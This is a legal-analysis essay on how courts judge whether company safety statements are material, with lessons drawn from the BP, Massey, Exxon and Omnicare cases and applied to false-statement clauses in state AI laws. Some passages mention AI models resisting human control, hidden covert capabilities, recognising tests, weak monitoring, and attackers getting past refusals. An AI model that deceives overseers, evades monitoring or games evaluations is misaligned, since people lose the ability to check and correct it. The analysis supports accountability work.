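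The legislatures didn't set a number for this limit, and it should be lower for larger disasters. For an incident that kills 1,000 people, 1 in 10,000 a year seems high enough. If five developers each posed that risk independently, a state official would have to plan for a chance of at least one such incident of about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 1 in 200 over a decade.

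## How courts have treated company statements about safety and risk controls

Courts have ruled on company statements about mine safety, oil spills, cybersecurity and driverless cars. Shareholders brought most of these cases after an accident cost them money. The case most similar to one under the state AI laws is *People v. Exxon Mobil*. New York's attorney general sued over the company's statements about how it managed a long-term risk, and lost at trial in 2019.

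### Puffery

Courts rarely hold a company liable for calling safety its first priority, even if it actually puts profit first. They call such statements puffery and treat them as immaterial because nobody can prove them false and no sensible reader would rely on them. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, adopted this doctrine in a case about Ford, according to a case law review by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Investors had objected to statements praising the quality and safety of Ford's products.

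Judge Keith Ellison's ruling in *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation* (2012) is the most detailed guide to what counts as puffery, because he had to sort 46 statements. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a spill of more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Investors said BP had been misleading them about safety since January 2007.

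The judge dismissed the claims about most of the statements. General talk of "progress" was "too squishy", he wrote, borrowing the phrase from an earlier case, because even detailed evidence of safety failures couldn't show whether BP was making progress. But BP had also claimed progress on ten recommendations from a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker, which it had set up after a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. Those recommendations gave investors something to measure BP against. Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas Offers Guidance as to the Types of Representations*, a summary of the ruling, lists more examples on each side of the line:

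| Too vague to sue over | Specific enough to sue over |
|---|---|
| "Safety remains our number one priority and we can see clear progress" | BP was making good progress on the Baker panel's recommendations |
| BP had built up its assets by taking and managing risks | BP and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of spilled oil a day |
| Safe operations came before cost savings | BP did not tolerate retaliation against workers who raised safety concerns |

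Seven weeks into the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP was collecting 15,000 barrels a day, about 3% of the spill-recovery figure it had claimed, according to The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit, Though Narrowed, Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012).

Ellison also refused to treat BP's earlier accidents as proof that it had lied about managing risk, since a company can manage a risk and still have accidents. Similarly, an AI developer that says it manages the risk of misuse hasn't lied just because somebody misuses its model. The attorney general would have to show that a particular safeguard was missing, or weaker than the developer said. Mondaq reports that investors could sue BP for not doing what it said, but not on the ground that the measures it promised weren't good enough. An AI developer's safety framework may likewise be too weak without containing a false statement.

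The rulings on BP's operating management system, a company-wide set of safety procedures, are harder to reconcile. BP said the system governed how "every BP project, site, operation and facility" was managed, and the judge found this too vague. But he let investors sue over a statement that BP had begun to implement the system across all its operations. That statement appeared in the same sentence as a claim about the Baker recommendations. The word "every" evidently doesn't make a claim testable if the rest of the sentence is vague, and it is hard to say what "governing" a facility involves.

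The investors then rewrote their complaint. Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, dismissed only part of it. Most of the claims about safety procedures and spill response went ahead, according to Stoll Berne's *Securities class action against BP allowed to proceed*. By 2014, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2014), the main allegation about the years before the explosion was that BP had falsely said it was rolling out the system worldwide.

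No jury in the class action decided whether that claim was material. Ellison let investors who bought shares after the explosion sue as a class, but not those who bought before it, because the earlier buyers had no acceptable way to measure their losses together. The class action settled, with final judgment in February 2017, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

BP's statements about the size of the spill were easier to test. On 28 April 2010, an executive publicly gave a best estimate of 1,000 barrels a day. An internal BP document from the day before gave a best guess of 5,758 and a high estimate of 14,266. The judge let investors sue over the difference, and BP later agreed to pay a $525 million penalty to settle the SEC's own case about the flow rate, according to NYU Law. An AI developer that reports an incident to the state and presents its lowest internal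 estimate of the harm as its best one would be in a similar position. The developer couldn't use urgency as an excuse, because it would already have the higher figure, as BP did.

In a separate ruling on claims by another group of investors, Ellison found some of BP's statements materially misleading but dismissed the claims because the investors hadn't alleged enough to show that BP intended to deceive them or was severely reckless. A state attorney general suing under the AI laws doesn't have to prove either, although the good-faith exception protects a developer that was honest and reasonable. Some cases that fail under securities law could therefore succeed under the AI laws.

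### Massey Energy's injury rate

A month after the first BP ruling, Judge Irene Berger let investors' case against the coal company Massey Energy go ahead over both an allegedly false safety statistic and the slogans that went with it. Massey had promised to improve after a fire killed two of its miners in 2006. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 more. Berger assumed that the investors' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage (*In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, 2012).

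Massey regularly told investors its rate of injuries that kept miners off work or on restricted duties. The rate is the number of such injuries multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked, which is roughly the number of injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Five months after the explosion, Massey admitted that its figures had been too low:

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
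| Reported rate | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| Corrected rate | 2.63 | 2.52 | 2.33 |

Massey had called its 2009 rate the best in its history, but the corrected figure was worse than the one it had originally reported for 2007. Massey blamed lapses in its reporting procedures. Miners testified that the company discouraged injured workers from filling out the paperwork and paid some of them to sit in the bathhouse instead.

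Berger found a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the rate important, relying mainly on how Massey had used it. The company had put the rate in press releases, official filings and presentations to analysts, boasted that it fell every year, and told investors that a safe mine was a profitable one. This reasoning applies easily to AI because it doesn't depend on the reader being an investor. A developer that keeps citing a test score as evidence that its models are safe will struggle to argue later that the score didn't matter.

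The judge also refused to treat Massey's claim to be an "industry leader" in safety as puffery, because investors could compare its record with other companies'. In 2009, for example, 35% of the citations at its large underground mines were for violations likely to cause serious injury, against a national average of 31.4%. BP, by contrast, had said only that it wanted to become a leader.

The judge in the Massey case went further than Ellison by letting investors sue over statements that safety came first, partly because Massey had linked safety so closely to its business success. An attorney general can't count on other courts doing the same. The two rulings are easier to reconcile if a slogan can become material when a company backs it with figures, as Massey did.

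Massey had also warned investors that violations occurred "from time to time", but in 2009 inspectors shut down parts of the Upper Big Branch mine alone 54 times, or about once a week. The company replied that anyone could have looked up its violations on the regulator's website. Berger left that argument for later because it depended on whether investors could realistically have used the site to work out the company's overall record. She added that investors couldn't have learned from the website about Massey's alleged practice of warning miners when inspectors arrived.

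The judge denied the motions to dismiss in full, and Massey's investors later received a $265 million settlement, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), a page by Labaton, a law firm that represented them. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the federal mine safety regulator concluded that managers had kept an accurate set of inspection books for themselves and a sanitised set to mislead inspectors.

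### Technical terms and specific controls

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, described its cars as both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4" autonomy. Investors sued both companies after a Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise argued that the two descriptions meant the same thing, but a federal court in Michigan disagreed in March 2025, according to Pao and colleagues. The court reasoned that reasonable investors would have taken "fully driverless" to mean only that there was no safety driver in the car, which was true. But an engineering standard defines "Level 4", so the court could compare the cars with that definition.

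Cruise had also suggested publicly that the car stopped on impact, without mentioning that it dragged the pedestrian. The court compared this account with what the company had to tell regulators and found that the investors had adequately alleged falsity and intent. The court granted the motion to dismiss in part, and a ruling at that stage doesn't establish that Cruise misled anyone.

Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, non-technical language in public. That would make AI developers harder to sue, but it would also make their statements less useful to the officials and experts who need to compare models. The advice is also risky for New York frameworks, which must explain "in detail" how a developer handles each subject. A developer can use a technical term safely if it defines the term and uses it consistently.

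In *SEC v. SolarWinds*, the disputed claims were about particular security controls. Russian hackers had used SolarWinds' software to break into government agencies and companies, in an attack that became public in December 2020. For years, SolarWinds had posted a "Security Statement" on its website saying, among other things, that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems. The SEC alleged that weak passwords and excessive access were common inside the company.

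In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the fraud claim based on the Security Statement proceed. He dismissed most of the rest of the case, including claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised SolarWinds's security in general terms. The company objected that the Security Statement was for customers, but the judge noted that investors could read the website too. He also thought security was obviously important to a software company whose customers cared about it. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false. But the ruling supports treating a safety page written for customers as a statement that can also mislead officials.

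A company's account of a particular event is also harder to dismiss as puffery. In 2022, a federal judge let investors sue Peabody Energy, another coal company, over its statements about a fire at one of its mines, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022). The judge dismissed the other challenged statements as puffery, opinion or protected forecasts.

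### Exxon's two carbon costs

New York's Martin Act, the state's main securities-fraud law, lets the attorney general sue without proving that a company intended to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on what it said. The attorney general must still prove that a misstatement was material, and New York courts use the test from *TSC*. Martin Act cases therefore resemble cases under the AI laws much more than shareholder lawsuits do. Ostrager (2019) decided *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* after a twelve-day trial with eighteen witnesses.

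In 2013 shareholders asked Exxon how it was planning for climate regulation. Exxon agreed to publish two reports if they withdrew two proposed resolutions, and the reports came out in March 2014. They covered two different figures:

- The *proxy cost of carbon* was Exxon's estimate of how all future climate policies would affect demand for energy. In the richer countries it approached $60 a ton by 2030 and $80 by 2040. A higher proxy cost meant lower forecast demand, which lowered the oil price that Exxon assumed when it evaluated investments.
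- *Greenhouse gas costs* were the expenses that a particular project might face, such as a local carbon tax. They were generally lower than the proxy cost, and planners could replace the company's default figures with better local information. In the Canadian province of Alberta, for example, they used the existing law, which taxed only a percentage of emissions.

The attorney general argued that the reports led readers to think Exxon applied the higher figure to its projects. The difference could be large. For a project that emits 1 million tons of carbon dioxide in a year, a cost of $80 a ton would reduce that year's income by $80 million, but a local tax of $30 a ton on a fifth of the emissions would reduce it by only $6 million.

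The judge first found that the reports weren't misleading, because they treated the two figures as separate and said that Exxon required its businesses to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate". He conceded that the sentence with those words could perhaps have been in bold type.

Some evidence supported the attorney general. One report also said that "all significant proposed projects" had to include a cost of carbon. In 2016 Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told shareholders that the price of carbon in its energy forecast "gets put into all of our economic models". A Wells Fargo analyst then wrote that Exxon placed a proxy cost of $20 to $80 a ton on all its future developments, so at least one professional reader seems to have got the impression that the attorney general complained about. Ostrager thought that Tillerson's remark fitted his trial testimony that the proxy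 cost affected projects through the assumed oil price. He also thought that the analyst's understanding, right or wrong, shouldn't have affected the analyst's overall view of the shares.

### What Exxon's investors would have cared about

Ostrager found that the alleged misstatements weren't material either. In his view, reasonable investors cared about Exxon's financial results and its proved reserves, the oil and gas it was reasonably certain it could produce at a profit. The Wells Fargo analyst testified that cash flow was the most important concern for any investor. The attorney general did not claim that Exxon's annual filings misstated any of these figures.

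The judge thought that reasonable investors would not have cared about:

- how Exxon decided when it was appropriate to apply greenhouse gas costs to a project;
- speculative assumptions about costs decades away, for projects that Exxon hadn't identified;
- general descriptions of its approach, which didn't "guarantee some concrete fact or outcome".

The judge relied on several kinds of evidence. The analyst didn't read the reports until about a year after they came out, and he didn't recall learning anything new from them. Exxon's share price didn't rise the day after the company published them. The price fell in January 2016 after a newspaper reported that California was investigating the company, but the judge didn't accept that news of an investigation had corrected an earlier misstatement. The attorney general called no investor who claimed to have been misled.

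An expert for the attorney general also recalculated 27 of Exxon's internal models using the higher proxy cost. The projects' average rate of return was still 12.7%, and none became unprofitable. At least 19 of the 27 weren't models that Exxon used to make investment decisions, and the expert admitted that he didn't understand some of them.

The New York Attorney General's office disagreed with the ruling but decided not to appeal. In a letter to a federal court, *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Healey* (2020), it argued that the judge had wrongly considered only decisions to buy or sell shares, when investors also vote and put pressure on managers. The legal point is a good one, since the shareholders in *TSC* were deciding how to vote. The same analyst had also testified that it was important for him to know whether a company accounted for climate regulation in its projects' expenses. But the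 office's other example, an official who helped manage the votes of New York City's pension funds, hadn't read the reports when they came out.

### Which parts of the Exxon ruling apply to AI

The words "where appropriate" would also help an AI developer. If a framework says that the developer uses outside testers "where appropriate", readers can't assume that outsiders test every model. But the developer still has to judge when outside testing is appropriate. If it had decided in advance never to use outside testers, the sentence would be misleading.

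The expert's recalculation is also a useful model, even though it failed. An attorney general could rerun the developer's own decision process with the true figure and see whether the result changes. If a corrected test score would have required stronger safeguards or delayed a release, the error is probably material. If the developer would have acted the same way, the state's case is weaker, although an official outside the company might still have responded differently.

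Other parts of the ruling should not apply to AI developers. Ostrager reasoned that departures from Exxon's planning assumptions couldn't have altered the total mix because the company never published its internal models. A developer could make the same argument about any test result it kept secret. But under *Basic*, a company's need for secrecy doesn't affect whether a fact is important. A better reason for his conclusion is that Exxon's reports contained too little detail for investors to base any calculations on them.

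His point about distant and speculative costs also has limited force, because most of what a developer says in a system card is about tests it has already run and safeguards on a model people are already using. The point could apply to an essay about how a company would handle a superintelligent model in the 2040s.

The greatest difference between securities cases and AI safety cases is how to measure importance. The attorney general also claimed that Exxon should have written down the value of a gas facility in 2015. The judge answered that even if so, the amount was immaterial because it was less than 1% of Exxon's market value. By that measure, a danger of $4 billion in property damage would be immaterial for a developer worth $500 billion, although it is four times the minimum for a catastrophe under the AI laws. A safety official has no reason to compare the damage with the developer's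 market value, or to care whether investors reacted to a safety report.

*Exxon* is the only one of these cases that a court decided after a trial, and a single trial judge decided it. In the rulings on Massey, BP, SolarWinds and Cruise, the judges decided only whether the claims could proceed. A judge who declines to call a statement immaterial at that stage has found that a reasonable jury might consider it material. The dismissals are firmer guidance, because the judges found the statements too vague even if everything the investors alleged was true.

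In most of these cases, an accident or attack had already exposed the problem. Ellison concluded that BP might have overstated its progress partly because Deepwater Horizon so closely resembled BP's earlier disasters. An attorney general who sues an AI developer before anything has gone wrong will need to use test records, internal messages or witnesses to prove that a statement was false.

### Three sentences from AI frameworks

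Sentences in AI frameworks often combine vague and testable parts, so it helps to separate the two before asking whether an error is material. The examples below are from 2025 versions of two companies' frameworks. Anyone checking a statement should use the version in force when the company made it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* said that models with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. Nobody can measure "sufficiently", so a claim to have met that standard is close to BP's claim of progress. But "High" is a term the framework defines, like "Level 4", and "before deployment" refers to a date. If a company with this rule announced that it had complied but had switched on the safeguards a week after release, the announcement would be false. It would probably also be material, because the public would have been using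 a dangerous model without those safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a fuller assessment after an improvement of "4x or more in Effective Compute", a measure of how much computing power and better algorithms have improved a model. Effective Compute has to be estimated, and two competent researchers might get 3.8 and 4.1, so a claim about it is harder to test than most numerical claims. A developer that honestly reported 3.8 would have a good defence. If its staff had settled on 6 and it published 3 to avoid the fuller assessment, the false figure would clearly be material, because the true one would have obliged the developer to do that assessment.

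The same policy said that staff could "anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer" if they thought the company was breaking its rules. The claim that this named procedure exists is as testable as BP's claim that it didn't tolerate retaliation. If the channel didn't exist, or if it revealed employees' names to their managers, an official might wrongly take a lack of complaints as a sign that the company was following its framework, so the false statement would probably be material. An error in the officer's job title would not be material if the channel worked.

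A claim that "everyone who works on our models" can use the reporting channel is riskier for the developer. If outside contractors ran the bioweapons tests and could not use the channel, the claim would be false. Whether it was material would depend on what the contractors could have reported. If only they knew that the company had skipped some of the tests, an official would want to know that they had no safe way to report it.

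## Opinions, forecasts and the good-faith exception

A risk report usually ends with a judgement, such as "we believe the risk is low". Test records can't disprove this kind of judgement the way they can disprove a claim that a test took place. But officials may rely on the judgement more than on any single test result, so a developer shouldn't be able to escape the false-statement clause by putting "we believe" in front of a claim.

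### Three ways an opinion can mislead

*Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a company that provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents. Before selling shares to the public, Omnicare filed a registration statement, the disclosure document that federal law requires. In it, the company used the words "we believe" when stating that its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, arguing that the opinion was wrong but expressly not claiming that anyone had lied.

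The Court held that an opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" has already admitted that it might not be. But the Court left three routes to liability:

- **The speaker doesn't hold the opinion.** Anyone who states an opinion also states one fact, which is that they believe it.
- **The opinion contains a false fact.** The Court imagined a chief executive who believes that her company's televisions have the highest resolution because they use a patented technology. If they don't use it, her sincerity doesn't help.
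- **The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion.** If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will expect it to have made a meaningful legal inquiry. The statement can mislead them if the company never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers disagreed.

On every route, the false or missing fact must also be material. The Court sent the case back because neither lower court had considered the third route under the right standard. The lower courts were to examine, among other things, an allegation that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a heightened legal risk.

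Suppose an AI developer writes in a risk report, "We believe the risk that our model will help someone make a biological weapon is low, because it failed all six of our expert-level tests."

A developer that writes "we believe the risk is low" doesn't hold that belief if its staff and executives had all concluded that the risk was moderate and someone changed "moderate" to "low" to make the launch easier. The attorney general could prove this from drafts and messages. The change is probably material, since an official would want to know what the people who had seen the evidence thought. The case is harder if the head of biosecurity thinks the risk is moderate but the chief executive honestly thinks it is low. "We believe" may then be true of the person who makes the decision, which leaves the question of whether the developer should have disclosed the disagreement.

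The sentence contains a false statement of fact if the model passed one of the six tests. The staff may still sincerely think the risk is low, but an official would probably want to know which test the model passed. If the model had instead taken only five tests and failed them all, the developer's miscount might be trivial.

The third route applies if the model did fail all six tests, but only because it refused to answer most of the questions and the developer counted each refusal as a failure. Readers would assume that the model couldn't answer the questions, but an attacker who got past its refusals might be able to obtain the answers. An official would plan differently for that model, so omitting the refusals is material.

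A developer doesn't have to disclose every doubt. The Court said a company could leave out one junior lawyer's reservations if six senior colleagues had approved the practice. Similarly, a developer needn't mention that one of its seven evaluators would have chosen a higher rating, unless, for example, that evaluator was the only virologist in the group.

Readers infer more from some opinions than from others. The Court thought that saying you believe you have 1.3 million televisions in a warehouse implies more checking than saying you believe you have enough to meet demand. A developer that says it believes its filter stops "99.2%" of dangerous questions therefore implies that it measured the rate. Readers also expect more research behind a formal report than behind an answer on a podcast.

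### How well *Omnicare* fits the AI laws

The case interpreted Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which forbids untrue statements "of a material fact" in registration statements. The Court stressed the word "fact" and said that a ban on untrue statements "full stop" would have included opinions. The state AI laws forbid materially false or misleading statements and don't use the word "fact", so an attorney general could argue that they cover an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong.

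This argument has some textual support, but it would rarely change the result. The good-faith exception protects an honest opinion that was reasonable to state. If stating it wasn't reasonable, the developer has usually left out something about the opinion's weak basis, so the third route would apply anyway. The Court also reasoned that a speaker who offers only an opinion has told the truth about what they think, and that reasoning applies equally under the AI laws.

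Investors suing under Section 11 don't have to prove that a company intended to deceive them. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* questions whether the *Omnicare* test belongs in cases under Section 10 of the 1934 Act, which do require proof of intent. The AI clause is closer to Section 11 in this respect, though the good-faith exception makes honesty relevant.

Justice Antonin Scalia accepted the first two routes but thought the Court had made the third too broad. In his view, people who rely on an expert trust the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. This criticism is especially relevant to AI because experts disagree about how much testing is enough. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has an established way to measure how likely advanced models are to resist human control. If Scalia's view applied, a developer that sincerely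 thought its testing was adequate could call the risk low without misleading anyone. But the state legislatures required a statement to be reasonable as well as honest, which is closer to the majority's approach.

In *Omnicare*, the Court said that a company isn't liable for an opinion it didn't believe if the opinion turns out to be correct. The Court's example was a claim about television resolution, which anyone can check. The rule fits AI risk badly because a year without a catastrophe doesn't prove that the risk was low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe that year was 1 in 100, there would be none 99% of the time. A developer that hid its staff's real opinion shouldn't escape liability just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

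### When the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is weak

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that part of the report for METR in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

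Anthropic had based its rating on eight claims. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so the company was also relying partly on the models' limits. But it also claimed that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The review is a technical disagreement about how well the evidence supports these claims, and it doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone. It does help in considering whether a flaw in the reasoning can be material when the conclusion may be right, a question that may come up in other cases.

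The argument that flawed reasoning can't be material is that officials act on the conclusion. An emergency agency has no more cause to warn hospitals if the risk is low for a different reason than the developer gave. Experts also often criticise each other's reasoning, and developers would publish less of theirs if every weak step could lead to a fine.

The argument that it can is that officials also need to know how far to trust the conclusion. Suppose an official starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a model's risk is high. One method of assessment would detect a high risk 90% of the time, and another only 20% of the time. Neither ever raises a false alarm, and both produce a rating of "low". The chance that the risk is nevertheless high is:

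- with the better method: (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%
- with the worse method: (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) = 17%

The rating may be correct in both cases, but the official has about seven times as much reason to worry in the second. If the developer used the worse method and described it as the better one, the official might cancel checks that were still needed. The reason for a low rating also affects how likely the rating is to hold for the next model.

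The second argument is stronger, but it applies only if the developer has misdescribed its reasoning or evidence. If a developer accurately describes a weak argument, readers can see the weakness for themselves, and a court has no false statement to assess for materiality.

Withheld evidence makes this harder. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Here, *Omnicare* would require a court to read the public report as a whole, including its caveats. Anthropic acknowledged in its limitations section that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. The state laws also allow redactions for security. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the reviewers report that it made no redactions and that they didn't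 change their conclusions. A court would probably count that as evidence of good faith.

Outside criticism can affect what a developer may reasonably say later. If reviewers tell a developer that its methods might miss a high risk, and the developer then uses the same methods to give a more capable model the same rating, it is like a company whose lawyers disagreed with it. It can still defend its opinion, but it should mention the criticism or explain why the methods are good enough. It can also correct the original document. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

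### What the good-faith exception requires

Under the good-faith exception, which was added late to California's bill, a false and material statement is not a violation if it was honest and reasonable under the circumstances.

To qualify for the exception, a developer's statement must be both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a chief executive tells a journalist, from memory, that the company tests every model for cyberattack capability. He believes it, but the company stopped testing its smaller models a year ago, and he could have found that out with one phone call. He spoke in good faith, but the statement probably wasn't reasonable. Suppose instead that all the published evidence supports a claim, but the executive making it has seen an unpublished result that contradicts it. The claim would sound reasonable to an outsider, but she didn't make it in good faith.

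The statement itself must be reasonable, so a reasonable belief may not be enough. For example, staff may have decent grounds for thinking that a model is probably safe, but that doesn't make it reasonable to announce that the model is certainly safe. The lack of settled methods that Cotra describes will make it hard for an attorney general to show that a developer departed from accepted practice, but it will also make it hard for a developer to defend a confident claim that its model would never resist human control.

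"Under the circumstances" should also allow for how little time a developer has to write an urgent incident report.

### Who has to prove good faith

The developer probably has to prove that the exception applies. American courts usually put that burden on whoever relies on an exception to a statute, and California's exception is in a separate paragraph from the ban. The developer also has most of the evidence about what its staff knew and checked.

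A developer could find some support for the opposite view in the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee wrote that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" an honest and reasonable one. If honesty and reasonableness are part of the definition, the state arguably has to disprove them. But elsewhere the committee described the change as "exempting" such statements, which suggests an ordinary exception. Because the clause restricts speech on a public controversy, a court might also require the state to prove fault to avoid a constitutional problem.

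Developers should assume that they will have to prove that the good-faith exception applies. They should keep a record of who approved a rating, what evidence those people had seen and who disagreed.

### How the exception differs from materiality

Materiality depends on how important the error is to the reader, while the exception depends on the speaker's honesty and care. A statement can therefore fail one test and pass the other:

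| | Important to a safety official | Unimportant to a safety official |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest and reasonable** | A developer reports that its model failed a bioweapons test. Its staff had checked the scoring software carefully, but a hidden bug had marked correct answers wrong. No violation, because of the exception. | A developer gives the wrong day for a completed test because of a clerical error that survived careful checking. No violation, for both reasons. |
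| **Dishonest or unreasonable** | A developer reports passing a security test that it never ran. Violation. | An executive knowingly says that a test took three weeks, when it took 19 days. No violation, because the error isn't material. |

Dishonesty can still be evidence that a statement is material, as the SEC's staff said about accounting errors. If the executive lied about the 19 days because the framework required three weeks of testing, the lie belongs in the bottom left box.

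A developer may undermine its own case if it argues both that it took care and that the statement was immaterial. Evidence that six senior people spent a week checking one sentence would show care, but it would also suggest that the sentence mattered.

### Forecasts

Developers also make forecasts, such as when a model might reach a dangerous capability or how well a safeguard will hold up. A forecast is an opinion about the future, so the three routes in *Omnicare* can apply to it too.

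Securities law gives forecasts extra protection through a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995 for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections. With some exceptions, it covers a statement that the company labels as a forecast and accompanies with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also covers a forecast if the investor can't prove that the company actually knew it was false. Many courts treat these conditions as alternatives, so good warnings can protect even a forecast that the company didn't believe.

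The AI laws have no such safe harbour. Suppose a developer writes, "We expect our next model to stay below our threshold for cyberattacks, although progress is hard to predict." If its internal projections all show the model crossing the threshold, the warning doesn't protect it, because the developer didn't make the statement in good faith. This difference from federal law is smaller than it looks, because the federal safe harbour wouldn't protect a company sued by the SEC. It applies only to private lawsuits, which the AI laws don't allow.

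An honest forecast doesn't become false because an unlikely event happens. If a developer gives its next model a 5% chance of crossing a threshold and the model crosses it, the developer may have been unlucky. But a poor record can make later forecasts unreasonable. If a developer makes ten independent 5% forecasts and the figure is right each time, the chance that four or more of the models will cross is about 1 in 1,000. If four did cross, repeating the 5% figure without explanation would be hard to defend.

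### The incentive to say nothing

One objection to the clause is that it rewards silence, especially in interviews and blog posts, because a developer that never mentions catastrophic risk can't make a false statement about it. The pressure to stay silent may be greatest on people with unpopular views, such as a researcher who thinks the danger is much greater than most experts admit.

Omnicare made a similar objection, and one of the Court's two practical answers was that companies would keep talking because they want to sell their products. This is less convincing for AI, since most customers don't buy a model because its developer has discussed how it could cause deaths. Some developers do have a reason to talk about safety, though. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "race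 to the top" that raises standards by showing how to build AI responsibly. The company has to discuss its safety work publicly to do that.

The Court's other answer, which applies more directly, is that a company can avoid misleading people by explaining the basis for its opinion or admitting how tentative it is. If the law discourages misleading opinions, the Court said, "that is all to the good". The researcher with unpopular views can be honest about both the opinion and its basis by saying, "I think the risk is above 10%, but this is a guess and my colleagues disagree."

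The disclosure duties also limit how much a large developer can leave unsaid, because it must report its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers don't have that duty, but they also have less reason to keep quiet, since the laws set no penalty for their false statements.

The good-faith exception and the materiality requirement protect much of what people say voluntarily. If a researcher misremembers a minor figure on a podcast, the mistake isn't material. If the mistake is material but the researcher had good reason to trust the figure, the exception applies. A company's lawyers may still tell staff to turn down interviews, because the company might have to prove its good faith in court. The disclosure duties don't make up for the lost interviews, since staff can reveal more in unscripted answers than the company does in a carefully edited report.

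Developers may also respond by making vaguer statements, since courts usually dismiss vague assurances as puffery. The California committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the required disclosures, so a developer may be able to comply in California with fairly general language. New York's requirement for more detail should make it harder to be vague in frameworks from 2027, but it doesn't cover interviews.

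## Proving that a statement mattered, and who decides

Test records can prove that a developer's statement was false, but not that the falsehood mattered. Parties in securities cases often use share prices to argue about whether a statement mattered. An AI case will need other evidence, including some from officials who are new to the job.

### What a share price can show

Economists use an *event study* to estimate how much news moved a share price. They use past trading to work out how the share normally moves with the market, then compare that with how it moved when the news came out. They often study the day the truth emerged, because a false reassurance may not move the price if it tells investors what they already believed.

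Suppose a newspaper reveals that a developer worth $500 billion never ran a safety test it had boasted about. Over the previous six months, the developer's shares typically moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day of the story, the market rises 0.5% and the shares fall 3.4%:

- expected return: 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6%
- actual return: −3.4%
- abnormal return: −3.4% − 0.6% = −4.0%

The abnormal return is the part of the share's movement that the market's movement doesn't explain. Here it is a 4% fall, worth $20 billion, which could still be chance. If the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.6%, a 4% fall is 2.5 standard deviations. Movements that large, up or down, would happen by chance on roughly 1 day in 80, so most economists would call this one statistically significant. They would also have to check that no other news, such as a poor earnings report,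 came out the same day.

The method can miss large losses. For this company, an abnormal movement has to exceed about 3.1%, or nearly $16 billion, to be significant at the usual 5% level. A lie that cost shareholders $10 billion might not produce a significant result. After *Matrixx*, a court shouldn't treat the lack of one as proof that the lie was immaterial even to investors.

The share price is a much worse guide to public danger. Suppose the missing test would have revealed a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model would help to kill 1,000 people. If the developer had to pay $10 million for each death, its expected cost would be $1 million a year, or 0.0002% of its value. No event study could detect an effect that small. Shareholders also don't bear the full cost of a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

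A fall in the share price can still help the state's case a little, because it may mean that investors expected customers or regulators to react. If the price doesn't move, that is almost no evidence about safety.

An event study needs a share price, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when California's clause took effect in January 2026. Even if a company lists its shares later, an event study can't measure the market's reaction to anything that came out while it was private. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but their huge advertising businesses can hide the effect of news about one model on their share prices.

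### When officials already knew

The most direct substitute for a share price is what officials did when they learned the truth. In *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), usually called *Escobar*, Justice Clarence Thomas explained for the U.S. Supreme Court how to use this kind of evidence.

Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by Massachusetts' Medicaid programme, died in 2009 after treatment at a mental health clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health. According to the complaint, only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy, and Medicaid paid without knowing about the staff's qualifications. Rivera's mother and stepfather sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government.

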